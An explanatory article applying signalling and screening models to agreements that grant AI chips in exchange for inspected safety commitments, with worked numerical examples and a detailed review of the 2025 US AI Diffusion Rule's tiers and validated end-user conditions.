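# Separating equilibria in agreements that trade AI chip access for verified safety commitments

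## The bargain and the game theory it rests on

In a compute-access agreement, a state grants a firm chips, licences or data-centre capacity on stated conditions. When those conditions are safety commitments, the firm promises to secure, test, limit or report the artificial intelligence (AI) systems it builds with the chips, and inspectors check compliance where they can. The firm badly wants the chips, and the state wants the promises kept but does not know whether the firm intends to keep them.

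Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives conditions under which an offer of chip access separates developers who will keep their safety commitments from those who will not. It also gives conditions under which a deal lasts when the parties meet again year after year, and it explains why many suppliers and buyers may settle in one host country. Economists answered each of these questions long ago for workers, insurers, cartels and cities, but no published model appears to combine the answers for AI chips.

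### Chips, and who can withhold them

AI chips are high-end data-centre processors, which developers link by the thousands to train models and then run them for users. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power ("compute") is easier for governments to control than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. A large cluster of chips is hard to hide because it draws so much electricity. Its owner can keep others from using it, and outsiders can measure its size. A few companies also dominate the key steps of chip production. Sastry, Heim and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms get more out of the same hardware and that some dangerous, specialised models need little compute, so a bargain over chips would mostly cover the largest projects.

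In 2024 and 2025, electric power was usually what limited new AI capacity. By 2026 it was chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. In November 2025 its chief executive put demand at about three times what the company could produce, and customers have since booked its newest production line through 2028. Memory is also scarce. Three companies make most of it, and the stacked high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. These manufacturers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and a new factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. As a result, renting an H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2023,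 costs more now than it did several years ago, which is unusual for computer hardware.

In April 2026 TSMC's chief executive said that the shortage could end in 2027. By October the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, published by the Korean outlet iNews24. Martin (2026) writes in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* that Nvidia has indicated global capacity could fall about $100 billion short of what its customers want next year. In the three months to late October Nvidia raised its commitments to buy components and capacity from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

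Exporting states can deny chips by law. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on export licences. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales of certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In November, BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Roughly 40 countries were already covered, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS also began requiring licences worldwide for chips bound for any data centre that rents large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in China or other states under US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity. That equals about 750 H100s,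 according to TechCrunch, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop firms from getting around the limits on physical shipments by renting compute.

Chipmakers decide who gets the chips they are allowed to sell. When regulatory uncertainty stalled sales of the older H200 chip to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved the manufacturing capacity to a newer product with confirmed American orders, CNAS reports. Cloud companies also ration computing capacity. *Sold Out*, from the newsletter AI Central (2026), reports that Google told Meta in March that it could not supply all the capacity Meta wanted on Google's Gemini models, while Google was paying SpaceX $920 million a month to use 110,000 Nvidia chips. Host jurisdictions, the countries where the data centres are located, govern them through their laws.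 Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

A developer therefore needs several permissions at once, and if it is refused one, it looks for a workaround through another. This makes the outside option (what a party gets if it refuses the agreement) hard to determine, because a firm without an export licence may still be able to rent chips.

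### What a firm can promise

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 explicitly offered access to large clusters to those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", as the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized it. BIS never enforced the rule and has now rescinded it.

| Commitment | What the firm promises | What an inspector could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards | To guard the chips and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft | Locks, access logs, results of test break-ins |
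| Pre-release testing | To let outsiders probe a model for dangerous abilities before release | Test results, and proof that the firm released the model it submitted |
| Limits on training | To keep training runs below a stated size, or to leave some kinds of model unbuilt | Chip counts, running times, power use |
| Reporting | To tell the state about large training runs, customers and incidents | Mismatches between the reports and other records |
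| No resale | To keep the chips, and remote access to them, from barred parties | Whether the chips are where they should be, and who uses them |

A commitment is verifiable to the extent that an outsider can detect a breach at an acceptable cost without relying on the firm's own account. Promises about countable things are easier to verify, so "no more than 10,000 chips at this address" is a far easier promise to check than "responsible development". The January 2026 rule on sales to China contains both kinds of promise. Its text in the Federal Register caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to American customers, which an auditor can check from sales records. It also requires that foundry capacity for American customers not be diverted to make the exported chips, but nobody can observe which chips a factory would otherwise have made. CNAS doubts that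 any company could credibly certify that it meets this requirement, since all AI chips draw on the same pool of wafers, memory and packaging.

Secrecy is the other obstacle. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay written before the 2024 US election, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that the evidence an outsider would need may expose trade secrets, private data or security arrangements. He suggests neutral auditors who confirm a claim without passing on the evidence behind it. Auditors can be fooled, though, and he gives the example of a laboratory that carefully chooses which model to show them. A separate literature covers how much inspectors can detect in practice, which depends on their instruments and access.

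### Sorting by cost

The firm knows its intentions but the state does not, so game theorists give the firm a type, a fixed fact about it that only the firm can see. Two types are enough for most purposes. A committed developer finds the safety commitments easy to keep, perhaps because it would have taken most of the precautions anyway, while an uncommitted developer finds them burdensome. The state holds a belief, which is the probability it assigns to the firm being the committed type, and revises it when it sees what the firm does.

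A landlord with a flat to let has the same problem. Suppose half the applicants plan to live in the flat quietly and the other half plan to sublet it by the night to tourists, which wears it out. Competition keeps rents equal to landlords' costs, so a tenant known to be quiet would pay 900 a month and a known subletter 1,200 (the figures are invented). Claiming to be quiet costs nothing, so every applicant does it and the landlord learns nothing from the claim.

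Now suppose the lease includes a set number of landlord visits each month. For each visit, a quiet tenant has to do some tidying, worth 20, while a subletter has to clear the guests out and loses 100 in bookings. With four visits, the quiet tenant gives up 80 to save 300 in rent, so he signs. The subletter would lose 400 to save 300, so he takes the ordinary lease. Their choices reveal which type each tenant is, which makes this a separating equilibrium. "Equilibrium" means that nobody gains by changing only their own choice and that beliefs match what people do.

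With a single visit, both types of applicant sign the lease, so the landlord cannot tell them apart and charges everyone the average, 1,050. A subletter who refused to sign would be identified and charged 1,200, so signing saves a subletter 150 and costs 100. Economists call this outcome a pooling equilibrium.

Requiring two visits produces an outcome in between. If every subletter signed, signing would save each of them 150 but cost 200, so they would do better to refuse. If none signed, signing would save 300, so each would want to sign. In equilibrium, half the subletters sign, two in three signatories are quiet, the rent is 1,000, and a subletter does equally well by signing or refusing. This equilibrium is partly separating because a refusal reveals that the tenant is a subletter, while a signature only raises the landlord's belief that the tenant is quiet from one half to two thirds.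 Real licensing schemes probably produce partial separation more often than full separation or none.

The order of moves also matters. In signalling, the informed party goes first with a costly act. Michael Spence introduced the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where workers who know their own ability buy education, and employers pay more to workers with a diploma because less able workers find it harder to earn. His model works even if the schooling teaches nothing useful, and it has many equilibria. In the flat example, any number of visits from four to fourteen separates the types, and if landlords believe that only people who accept ten visits are quiet, quiet tenants must accept ten.

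In screening, the uninformed party moves first by offering a menu of terms. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz, 1976) analyses insurers that offer full cover at a high price per unit of cover and partial cover at a lower one. Customers sort themselves because those who expect few accidents mind the gap in cover less. Because insurers compete, a policy that pools everyone cannot last, since a rival can design another that draws away only the low-risk customers. In some markets, no set of policies is stable. An exporting state that posts licence conditions is also screening, but while it controls the best chips, it can set terms without fear of being undercut. That changes once a rival supplier appears. A developer that opens itself to outside auditors before anyone demands audits is signalling.

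Both methods depend on the single-crossing condition, which requires each additional unit of commitment to be more burdensome for the uncommitted type than for the committed one. (The name comes from a graph of visits against rent, where a line joining the leases that a quiet tenant finds equally good crosses the corresponding line for a subletter only once.) This condition may not hold for chip agreements. Filling in a quarterly form burdens an honest firm and a dishonest one about equally. Inspections that expose trade secrets may even burden the careful developer more, if its secrets are more valuable. And where nobody checks, promises burden neither type, so they cannot separate the two.

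CNAS concludes that short supply gives the United States greater leverage. Firms will accept heavier conditions for chips they cannot get elsewhere, but that includes firms that intend to cheat. In the landlord example, if a subletter's gain from passing as a quiet tenant rose from 300 to 600, the landlord would need seven visits instead of four to keep subletters away. A state that wants its offer to separate honest firms from cheats must likewise make its conditions more burdensome for cheats as access to chips becomes more valuable.

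### After the chips arrive

Everything so far concerns hidden type, or what kind of firm is seeking the chips. Hidden action, or what the firm does once it has them, is a separate problem. Insurers call the first adverse selection and the second moral hazard. A sincere tenant may lose a job in March and start subletting in April. No screening beforehand would have caught this, but the prospect of inspection and eviction helps deter it. Brundage's standard for a trustworthy developer covers both problems, since it asks that outsiders be confident that the developer plans no harm now and that they would see a change of plan early enough to respond.

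The November 2026 rule sorts operators by type through a disclosure requirement. If a foreign data centre will not say enough about its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An honest operator can usually answer easily, so silence is informative. Two other provisions are aimed at later conduct. Chips that are already installed can need new authorisation if the use of their capacity changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. US-headquartered exempt recipients in the five newly listed countries must also report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

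In a single encounter, a firm that gains by cheating will cheat, but in a repeated game the state can withhold next year's chips, so the firm has to weigh today's gain against everything it would lose later. The firm's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much it values the future. The simplest arrangement is a trigger strategy, under which each side cooperates until someone reports a violation and then withdraws. Whether it works depends on how often inspectors catch real violations and how often they report false ones, since a false alarm can end a sound agreement. The state may also be tempted to impose worse terms once a firm has sunk billions into a site, which economists call hold-up. Brundage notes that a country can hardly prove today that it will not go back on a promise of long-term access.

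In a coordination game, players mainly want to match each other. Drivers, for example, care little which side of the road they use as long as everyone uses the same one, so either side is an equilibrium. Choosing where to build data centres is partly a coordination game. Chip suppliers prefer a country that already has buyers, power and accepted inspection rules, and buyers prefer a country that suppliers already serve. Suppliers and buyers could settle on any of several countries, and the one they choose may not be the best. An early lead, or a public announcement that all sides believe, may be enough to decide which country it is.

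## A basic model: chips offered to developers whose intentions are hidden

No published model seems to cover even a single round of this bargain, but two come close. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states racing to build a transformative AI system. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard stays out of the race. Paying the laggard money instead would not work, because the leader would stop paying once it was far enough ahead that the laggard no longer threatened it. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. When being first is worth a great deal, the bargain can work only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

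In Stafford and Trager's model, each state knows the other's type. Two extensions add hidden action by making it harder for each state to see what the other does, but types remain known. Patell and Guest (2026) model hidden types without trade in *Demonstrating Restraint*, where they study whether the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use overwhelming AI power to destroy them. In their game, one state is either restrained or aggressive and sends a costly signal. A second state then decides whether to attack while it still can. If the second state does not attack, the first gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit that advantage.

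Policy proposals include trades of chip access for safety commitments, though these concern states more than firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes offering or withholding access to the best chips as a way to get states to regulate the most advanced AI. Under "Chips for Peace", a framework published by Lawfare, states would regulate their own developers and share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out.

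Language models have proposed the exchange too. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) built simulated stakeholders from public records such as lobbying disclosures and company filings, then let them send each other offers about AI policies, including one of compute in return for safety. This is very weak evidence that real parties would agree to such a deal. A language model may repeat an idea from its training data, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can keep later events out of the prompt but not out of what the model has already learned. Their main scores measure whether a policy passed, which groups it affected and whether it helped or harmed them. *GPS-BENCH* also compares the simulated coalitions with commitments on the public record, but a resemblance to past deals does not show that a new one would hold. Using separate agents did not predict the effects on each group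 any better than fine-tuning a single model on the records.

### Inspection as the price of access

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Access to the chips is worth 10 to any developer. The state grants it to any developer that accepts a set amount of inspection, and a developer that refuses gets nothing. Each unit of inspection costs a committed developer 1, mostly in staff time. It costs an uncommitted developer 3, because it must also suspend or hide the work it does not want inspectors to see.

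With *e* units of inspection, the committed developer keeps 10 − *e*, so it accepts up to 10 units. The uncommitted developer keeps 10 − 3*e*, so it refuses anything above about 3.33 units. Any level between 3.33 and 10 therefore separates the two, because only the committed developer accepts. Both would accept 2 units, and neither would accept 12.

The state will not know these costs exactly, so it should not set the inspection requirement right at the lower limit. If a unit of inspection actually costs the uncommitted developer 1.5, the lower limit is 6.67. A requirement of 4 units would then let everyone in, while 8 units would still admit only committed developers.

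In one version of Patell and Guest's game, the single-crossing condition fails because a signal paid for in advance costs both types the same, and the aggressive state gains more from being trusted. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive state also deters the restrained one, so no separating equilibrium exists. The same would happen with chips if each unit of inspection cost every developer 1. Both types would accept up to 10 units and refuse more. If the uncommitted developer also expected to profit from misusing the chips, it would accept more inspection than the honest one.

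AI may narrow the gap in costs between committed and uncommitted developers. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) analyses people who can use AI to produce the work that others use to judge their ability. Over some range of quality, the less able use AI while the more able keep working by hand, because the less able save more by switching. Imitation becomes easier, and an outcome in which nobody can tell the two groups apart can persist. Something similar could happen with safety reports, risk assessments and answers to an inspector's questions. If AI cut the uncommitted developer's cost from 3 to 1.25 per unit, the state would have to require 8 units instead of 3.33, and a committed developer would keep only 2 of the 10 it gains from the chips. Inspections of buildings and hardware would be less affected, because a well-written document cannot replace a missing chip.

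### When another supplier will sell

Now suppose a rival sells chips without inspection. The rival's chips are slower or fewer, so a developer values them at 4. The committed developer accepts the state's terms only if 10 − *e* is at least 4, which caps inspection at 6 units. The uncommitted developer turns to the rival once 10 − 3*e* falls to 4, at 2 units. Inspection of 2 to 6 units now separates the two developers.

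| Value of the rival's chips | Inspection levels that separate | What a committed developer keeps at the lowest of these | What an uncommitted developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rival) | 3.33 to 10 | 6.67 | Nothing |
| 4 | 2 to 6 | 8 | The rival's chips |
| 8 | 0.67 to 2 | 9.33 | The rival's chips |
| 10 | None | – | The rival's chips |

With a rival in the market, the state needs only 2 units of inspection to separate the types, down from 3.33. But the uncommitted developer, which previously went without chips, now trains its models on the rival's hardware, which no one inspects. The state therefore loses most of the safety it wanted from separating the types. It also has less room for error, because the range of inspection levels that separate the types shrinks from 6.67 units to 4, and disappears when the rival's chips are as good as the state's.

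Using chips as leverage therefore requires the main producers to act together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that they would, because producing countries would have no reason to export their best chips to a "compute haven" that undercut their own security and regulation. Advanced chips are also hard to stockpile, so a developer cannot easily prepare for being refused them. The paper concedes that large importers without such regulation, like the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might resent limits on their access.

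### Catching a developer that cheats

So far inspection has worked only as a burden. It can also catch violations, and to see that effect on its own, suppose that inspection costs the firm nothing. An uncommitted developer that takes the chips and cheats gains 5 on top of the 10 if nobody notices. If inspectors catch it, it loses the chips and ends up 20 worse off than if it had never applied. With a detection probability of *p*, it can expect

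15(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 15 − 35*p*.

This falls to zero when *p* is 3/7, or about 43%. An uncommitted developer with no other supplier applies and cheats if *p* is below that, and stays away if it is above. If a rival offers chips worth 4, a detection probability of 31% is enough to deter the developer from applying, but it goes to the rival instead, as before.

A heavier penalty can make up for weaker detection. If a caught cheat lost 60 instead of 20, the state would need to catch only one in five. But inspectors can also raise false alarms, so a heavier penalty can drive off committed developers, the firms the state most wants to supply. A committed developer that faces a false-alarm rate of *ε* and a penalty of 20 can expect 10 − 30*ε*, so it applies if that rate is below one third. With a penalty of 60, it applies only if the rate is below one seventh.

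The 3/7 threshold applies when keeping the promises would cost the uncommitted developer at least 10, the full value of the chips to it. If keeping them would cost only 8, the developer could take the chips, keep its promises, and still gain 2. It prefers this to cheating once *p* reaches 37%. Both types then accept the chips and comply, so the state gets the conduct it wanted without learning which type it is dealing with.

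Patell and Guest find the same pattern for what international relations scholars call tying hands, where a state arranges to face a penalty only if it breaks its word. In their basic version, such a promise cannot separate restrained states from aggressive ones, but if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise, both types make it and keep it. They suggest escrow as one way to create this penalty, in which a state deposits assets with a third party and forfeits them if it breaks the commitment. Similarly, a developer could post a bond before its chips arrive.

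### How much trust it takes to supply everyone

A state without usable inspections has to decide based on how likely it thinks an applicant is to be committed. Suppose it gains 4 when a committed developer gets the chips, through trade and safer research, and loses 16 when an uncommitted one does. If it believes with probability *q* that an applicant is committed, supplying chips is worth 4*q* − 16(1 − *q*), which is positive only if *q* is above 80%. At 79% the state refuses everyone, including the many committed applicants, and at 81% it supplies everyone, including the uncommitted ones.

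If 90% of applicants are committed, supplying everyone is worth 2 per applicant. Perfect sorting would be worth 3.6, because the state would avoid the loss from supplying the other 10%. Inspection is therefore worth at most 1.6 per applicant, and if it costs more than that, the state is better off supplying everyone unconditionally.

A rival supplier lowers the threshold for supplying everyone. Suppose an uncommitted developer would do damage of 10 with the rival's chips. Refusing it saves the state only 6, so supplying everyone makes sense if the state believes a developer is at least 60% likely to be committed (assuming that the state gains nothing when committed firms buy from the rival). Chip exporters have good reason to tell their government that customers will buy elsewhere. The argument can be sound, but it depends on how good the rival's chips are and how much harm they allow, and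 exporters have an interest in exaggerating both.

### Which outcome to expect

When the state posts its terms first, it can choose any inspection level in the separating range, or offer a menu of several access levels. When developers volunteer for inspection, many levels are possible, as with the landlord's visits. If the state distrusts anyone who offers less than 7 units, committed developers have to offer 7, which leaves them with 3. The lowest level that keeps uncommitted developers out is 3.33, which leaves committed developers with 6.67. Economists call this the least-cost separating outcome, or the Riley outcome.

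In 1987 In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed the intuitive criterion, a rule for discarding unreasonable suspicions. When a developer makes an unexpected offer, the state stops suspecting any type that could not gain from that offer even if the state responded as favourably as possible. Suppose everyone expects 7 units and a developer offers 4. An uncommitted developer would end up with −2 even if the state trusted it completely, so it would rather not apply. A committed developer would keep 6 instead of 3. Only a committed developer has a reason to offer 4, so the state should accept. The same reasoning rules out every requirement above 3.33.

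The criterion rules out less when trust is already high. If the state believes that 90% of developers are committed, it may supply everyone without inspection, and every developer then keeps the full 10. Since no developer can do better, no unexpected offer can upset this arrangement. Separation at 3.33 also survives, because either type of developer would gain from being trusted without inspection, so the state may still suspect one that offers none. Which outcome holds depends on what the parties expect of each other. A committed developer prefers no inspection, since it keeps 10 instead of 6.67. The state prefers to sort developers if doing so costs it less than 1.6 per applicant.

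The result changes if the state grants chips in proportion to its trust, so that a developer it trusts at 90% gets access worth 9. With no inspection, both types get 9. A committed developer can do slightly better by offering a little over a third of a unit of inspection. An uncommitted developer would not copy this offer, because it would end up below 9 even with the state's full trust. Under the intuitive criterion, the state must then conclude that a developer making the offer is committed, so pooling is no longer an equilibrium. But once committed developers separate, a developer that makes no offer gets nothing, so uncommitted developers start copying the offer. They stop only when the offer reaches 3.33 units, which leaves committed developers with 6.67 instead of the 9 they got when nobody offered inspection. In this version, committed developers prefer pooling whenever the state's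 initial trust is above two thirds. A developer's reluctance to accept inspection therefore does not prove that it is uncommitted, particularly in an industry that the state already trusts.

The same criterion leads to a bleaker result when the signal is a promise about later conduct. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies a borrower who offers an interest rate, receives an investment, and then either repays or defaults and loses an endowment whose size only she knows. If investors could see that her endowment was large, she would offer a rate of 0.5 and gain 0.25. A borrower whose endowment is only 0.39 can credibly offer just 0.3, which gains her 0.21. But if investors trusted everyone who offered 0.5, she would offer it too, since she could default without paying it and gain 0.61. Li proves that in every equilibrium that passes the intuitive criterion, all borrowers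 gain only what the one with the smallest endowment would gain if investors knew its size.

A developer that receives chips before it has to keep its safety promises is in the borrower's position. If the state cannot see how much a firm would lose by breaking its word, the most ambitious promises appeal to firms that plan to break them, and other firms do not benefit from having a lot to lose. Li concludes that disclosure before the contract helps only if it can rule out the worst type. For chips, requiring every recipient to post a minimum bond would help more than praising the firms with the best reputations. Li's result covers a single deal, and private information matters more in earlier models of long relationships.

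### Pledges with nothing attached

Governments have mostly relied on public promises, which are simpler than any of these arrangements. Both types of developer can sign such a promise, and it involves no chip access or inspection.

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. These included commitments to test their models, protect model weights and report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

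*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on the eight commitments, using 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 gave enough evidence. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places with at least 60% each, and companies that signed early tended to score higher. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

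A zero means only that the search found no adequate public evidence. A company may protect its weights well without saying how, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. An outsider cannot distinguish such a company from one that does not protect its weights. Some signatories also hardly develop models, so a promise to guard weights suits them poorly. Wang and colleagues add that nobody can tell which actions the companies took because of the pledge and which they would have taken anyway. All 16 companies made the pledge, and differences between them appeared only when someone looked for evidence of what they had done.

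In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies endorsed internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, outside audits, and an independent board committee to review progress. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing them.

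Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* carries a critique by a writer whose team negotiated with companies for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks. By law, CFIUS agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the one-page pact, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls. The writer notes that a government lawyer would strike both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The only thing the companies say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

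Outside audits could still make the accord more informative than the 2023 commitments, if auditors published their findings or if a company lost something it wanted after a bad audit. Separate talks may go further. In August the White House and several of the same companies discussed a framework for government review of models before launch, but SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports no plan to publish the details.

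The signatories presented the accord as a beginning. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters it was not the only thing they would ever do. Jensen Huang of Nvidia saw no conflict between safety and innovation, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the companies had to work together to win the AI race safely. Trump argued that the models' complexity would make them very hard for outsiders to examine.

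Wang and colleagues criticise the results of voluntary pledges but accept that such pledges let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than avoiding lawsuits, and follow one approach across countries with different laws. The 2023 commitments also outlasted the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

Firms may even want to bind themselves. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which companies race because the rewards for being first are so large, although each might prefer a slower and safer race. In some cases a firm gains from committing to slow down, but others have to find the commitment credible. A public pledge has some force, since a company that openly breaks it will be embarrassed. In the cheating example, though, if embarrassment lowered a firm's payoff by 5, compared with 20 for the formal penalty, the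 state would have to catch 75% of cheats instead of 43%.

### Developers that change

In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. This is hard to fit into any model in which a developer is permanently either committed or uncommitted. The company's type may have changed, or it may care about safety as much as before but have more to lose by pausing because of competition. An outsider would find it hard to tell which, and a state that had supplied chips because of the old pledge would face the same problem either way.

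Patell and Guest call this a type shift. It can happen because leaders leave, and those who stay may want different things once they have more power. In their game, the second state may believe the signal completely and still attack, because a restrained first state could turn aggressive before it gains its advantage. The second state holds back only if the probability of a type shift is no greater than the harm from war divided by the harm it would suffer if the first state exploited its advantage.

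The chip example has a similar limit. Suppose sorting has worked and the state is certain that a developer is committed. With a gain of 4 and a loss of 16, supplying the chips is a mistake if the chance that the developer changes before using the chips is above 20%. If a committed developer has a 5% chance of changing each year, the state's confidence that it is still committed falls below 80% in the fifth year. The state would have to test the developer again before then, or inspect closely enough that even a developer that had changed would find it better to comply.

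## The US AI Diffusion Rule of 2025: tiers of chip access

In its last full week in office, the Biden administration published a rule that came close to offering chips in exchange for verified conduct. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for advanced AI chips going to any country but set out several ways to get them more easily. Buyers that accepted heavier security and reporting duties could get far more chips. This made the rule a screening menu, as BIS intended when it wrote that limits on ordinary buyers would encourage firms to qualify for the better terms.

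### Three groups of countries

BIS put the United States in an allied group with 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. It chose them because their governments had taken measures against diversion (passing chips on to barred users) and because it expected firms there to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. A firm with its headquarters and data centre in this group needed no licence once it had signed a certificate promising not to pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough of them to train a frontier model. BIS took this to mean a model with unpublished weights whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

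The embargoed group contained Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS kept its strict rules for them and reviewed their license applications under a presumption of denial. Countries in neither the embargoed nor the allied group, such as Poland and Singapore, formed a middle group. Most of the menu was for buyers in these countries and for allied firms that wanted to build data centers there.

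| Route to chips | Who could use it | Main condition | Limit in units of total processing performance | Rough equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Buyers outside the embargoed group | The buyer certifies that it is under the limit | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | Buyers in the middle group | A licence and a firm purchase order | 790 million per country in total through 2027 | 49,000 |
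| Ordinary licence with government assurances | The same buyers | Their government commits to protecting the chips | Up to 1,580 million per country | 99,000 |
| National validated end-user | Firms from outside the embargoed group | Full security and reporting duties, and an agreement between governments | 633 million per firm per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000 rising to 320,000 |
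| Universal validated end-user | Firms from the allied group | Full security and reporting duties | Shares of the firm's own total | Depends on the firm |

The H100 figures assume 16,000 units per chip, the ratio implied by the TechCrunch estimate that The Vanguard USA cites.

By default, BIS would approve ordinary licence applications until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. Chips held by nationally validated firms did not count towards the cap, and several such firms could operate in one country. BIS set these firms' allowances to lag about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

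A universally validated firm could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. A firm headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of its computing power there. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore put up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in the middle group and up to 70,000 in any one country in it. The company would have needed to use at least four middle-group countries to reach the 25% limit.

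### What validated firms had to do

Both kinds of validated firm had to meet nearly the same conditions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security set out in a supplement to its export regulations. Their data centres had to follow the security controls behind FedRAMP High, the US government's most demanding standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The supplement also banned windows in the core server areas and required either a 24-hour guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.

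Each February and August, the firm had to report how many chips of each type it had bought, moved and installed at each facility, and how many it had lost or sold. It had to vet staff, keep records for five years and tell BIS if it failed to meet any requirement. It had to have no ties to military and intelligence users on BIS's lists, disclose most investors from the embargoed group, and show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or network equipment from companies in that group. The application rules, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, required applicants to consent to on-site reviews by US officials. Universally validated firms had to give BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data centre.

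A firm that broke the conditions could lose its validated status in one country or everywhere. Firms that met the conditions still needed further permission to train a frontier model outside the allied group, though they could run such models for users there and fine-tune them within limits.

The supplement covered every kind of commitment described earlier except pre-release testing for dangerous abilities. The menu could at best separate firms that would keep chips and weights secure from firms that would not, and a firm with very secure servers can still be careless about the models it builds on them.

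### Which duties could separate

Counting chips is the clearest case of a duty that burdens a diverter more than an honest operator. Both need staff to compile two reports a year, but an operator that has shipped a thousand chips to a barred customer must also falsify a record for each one and have something to show a visiting American official. Ownership disclosure has a similar effect. BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips, and such a subsidiary would have to hide its parent to qualify. How much harder these duties make cheating depends on how often inspectors check.

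Guards, alarms and windowless rooms cost an operator about the same whether or not it plans to divert chips. They may still deter a smuggler who intends to ship the chips elsewhere, because the smuggler would have to pay for a certified building and hardly use it, while an honest operator could advertise the building's security to its customers. They do much less to deter an operator that keeps the chips in place and secretly rents them to barred users, because those customers also benefit from the security. Usage logs, which the supplement required, are the only real obstacle to that kind of diversion.

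The ban on depending on Chinese equipment is harder to defend as a way to separate honest firms from dishonest ones, because its cost depends on what a firm bought in the past. An honest telecom company with years of Chinese hardware would have had to replace much of that hardware, while a new front company would have had nothing to replace. By making validated firms give up Chinese chips, BIS also forced them to choose whether American or Chinese supply was worth more to them.

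The small-order route could hardly separate honest buyers from dishonest ones, because signing a certificate is no harder for a liar. BIS reduced the risk by excluding sales through distributors and requiring exporters to report shipments above the equivalent of about 200 H100s. But the limit on small orders applied to each buyer separately, so 30 front companies buying the maximum for one year would together have obtained more than a country's whole cap through 2027. A full inspection would not have been worth the expense for a university that wanted a few hundred chips, so some pooling of honest and dishonest buyers was probably sensible.

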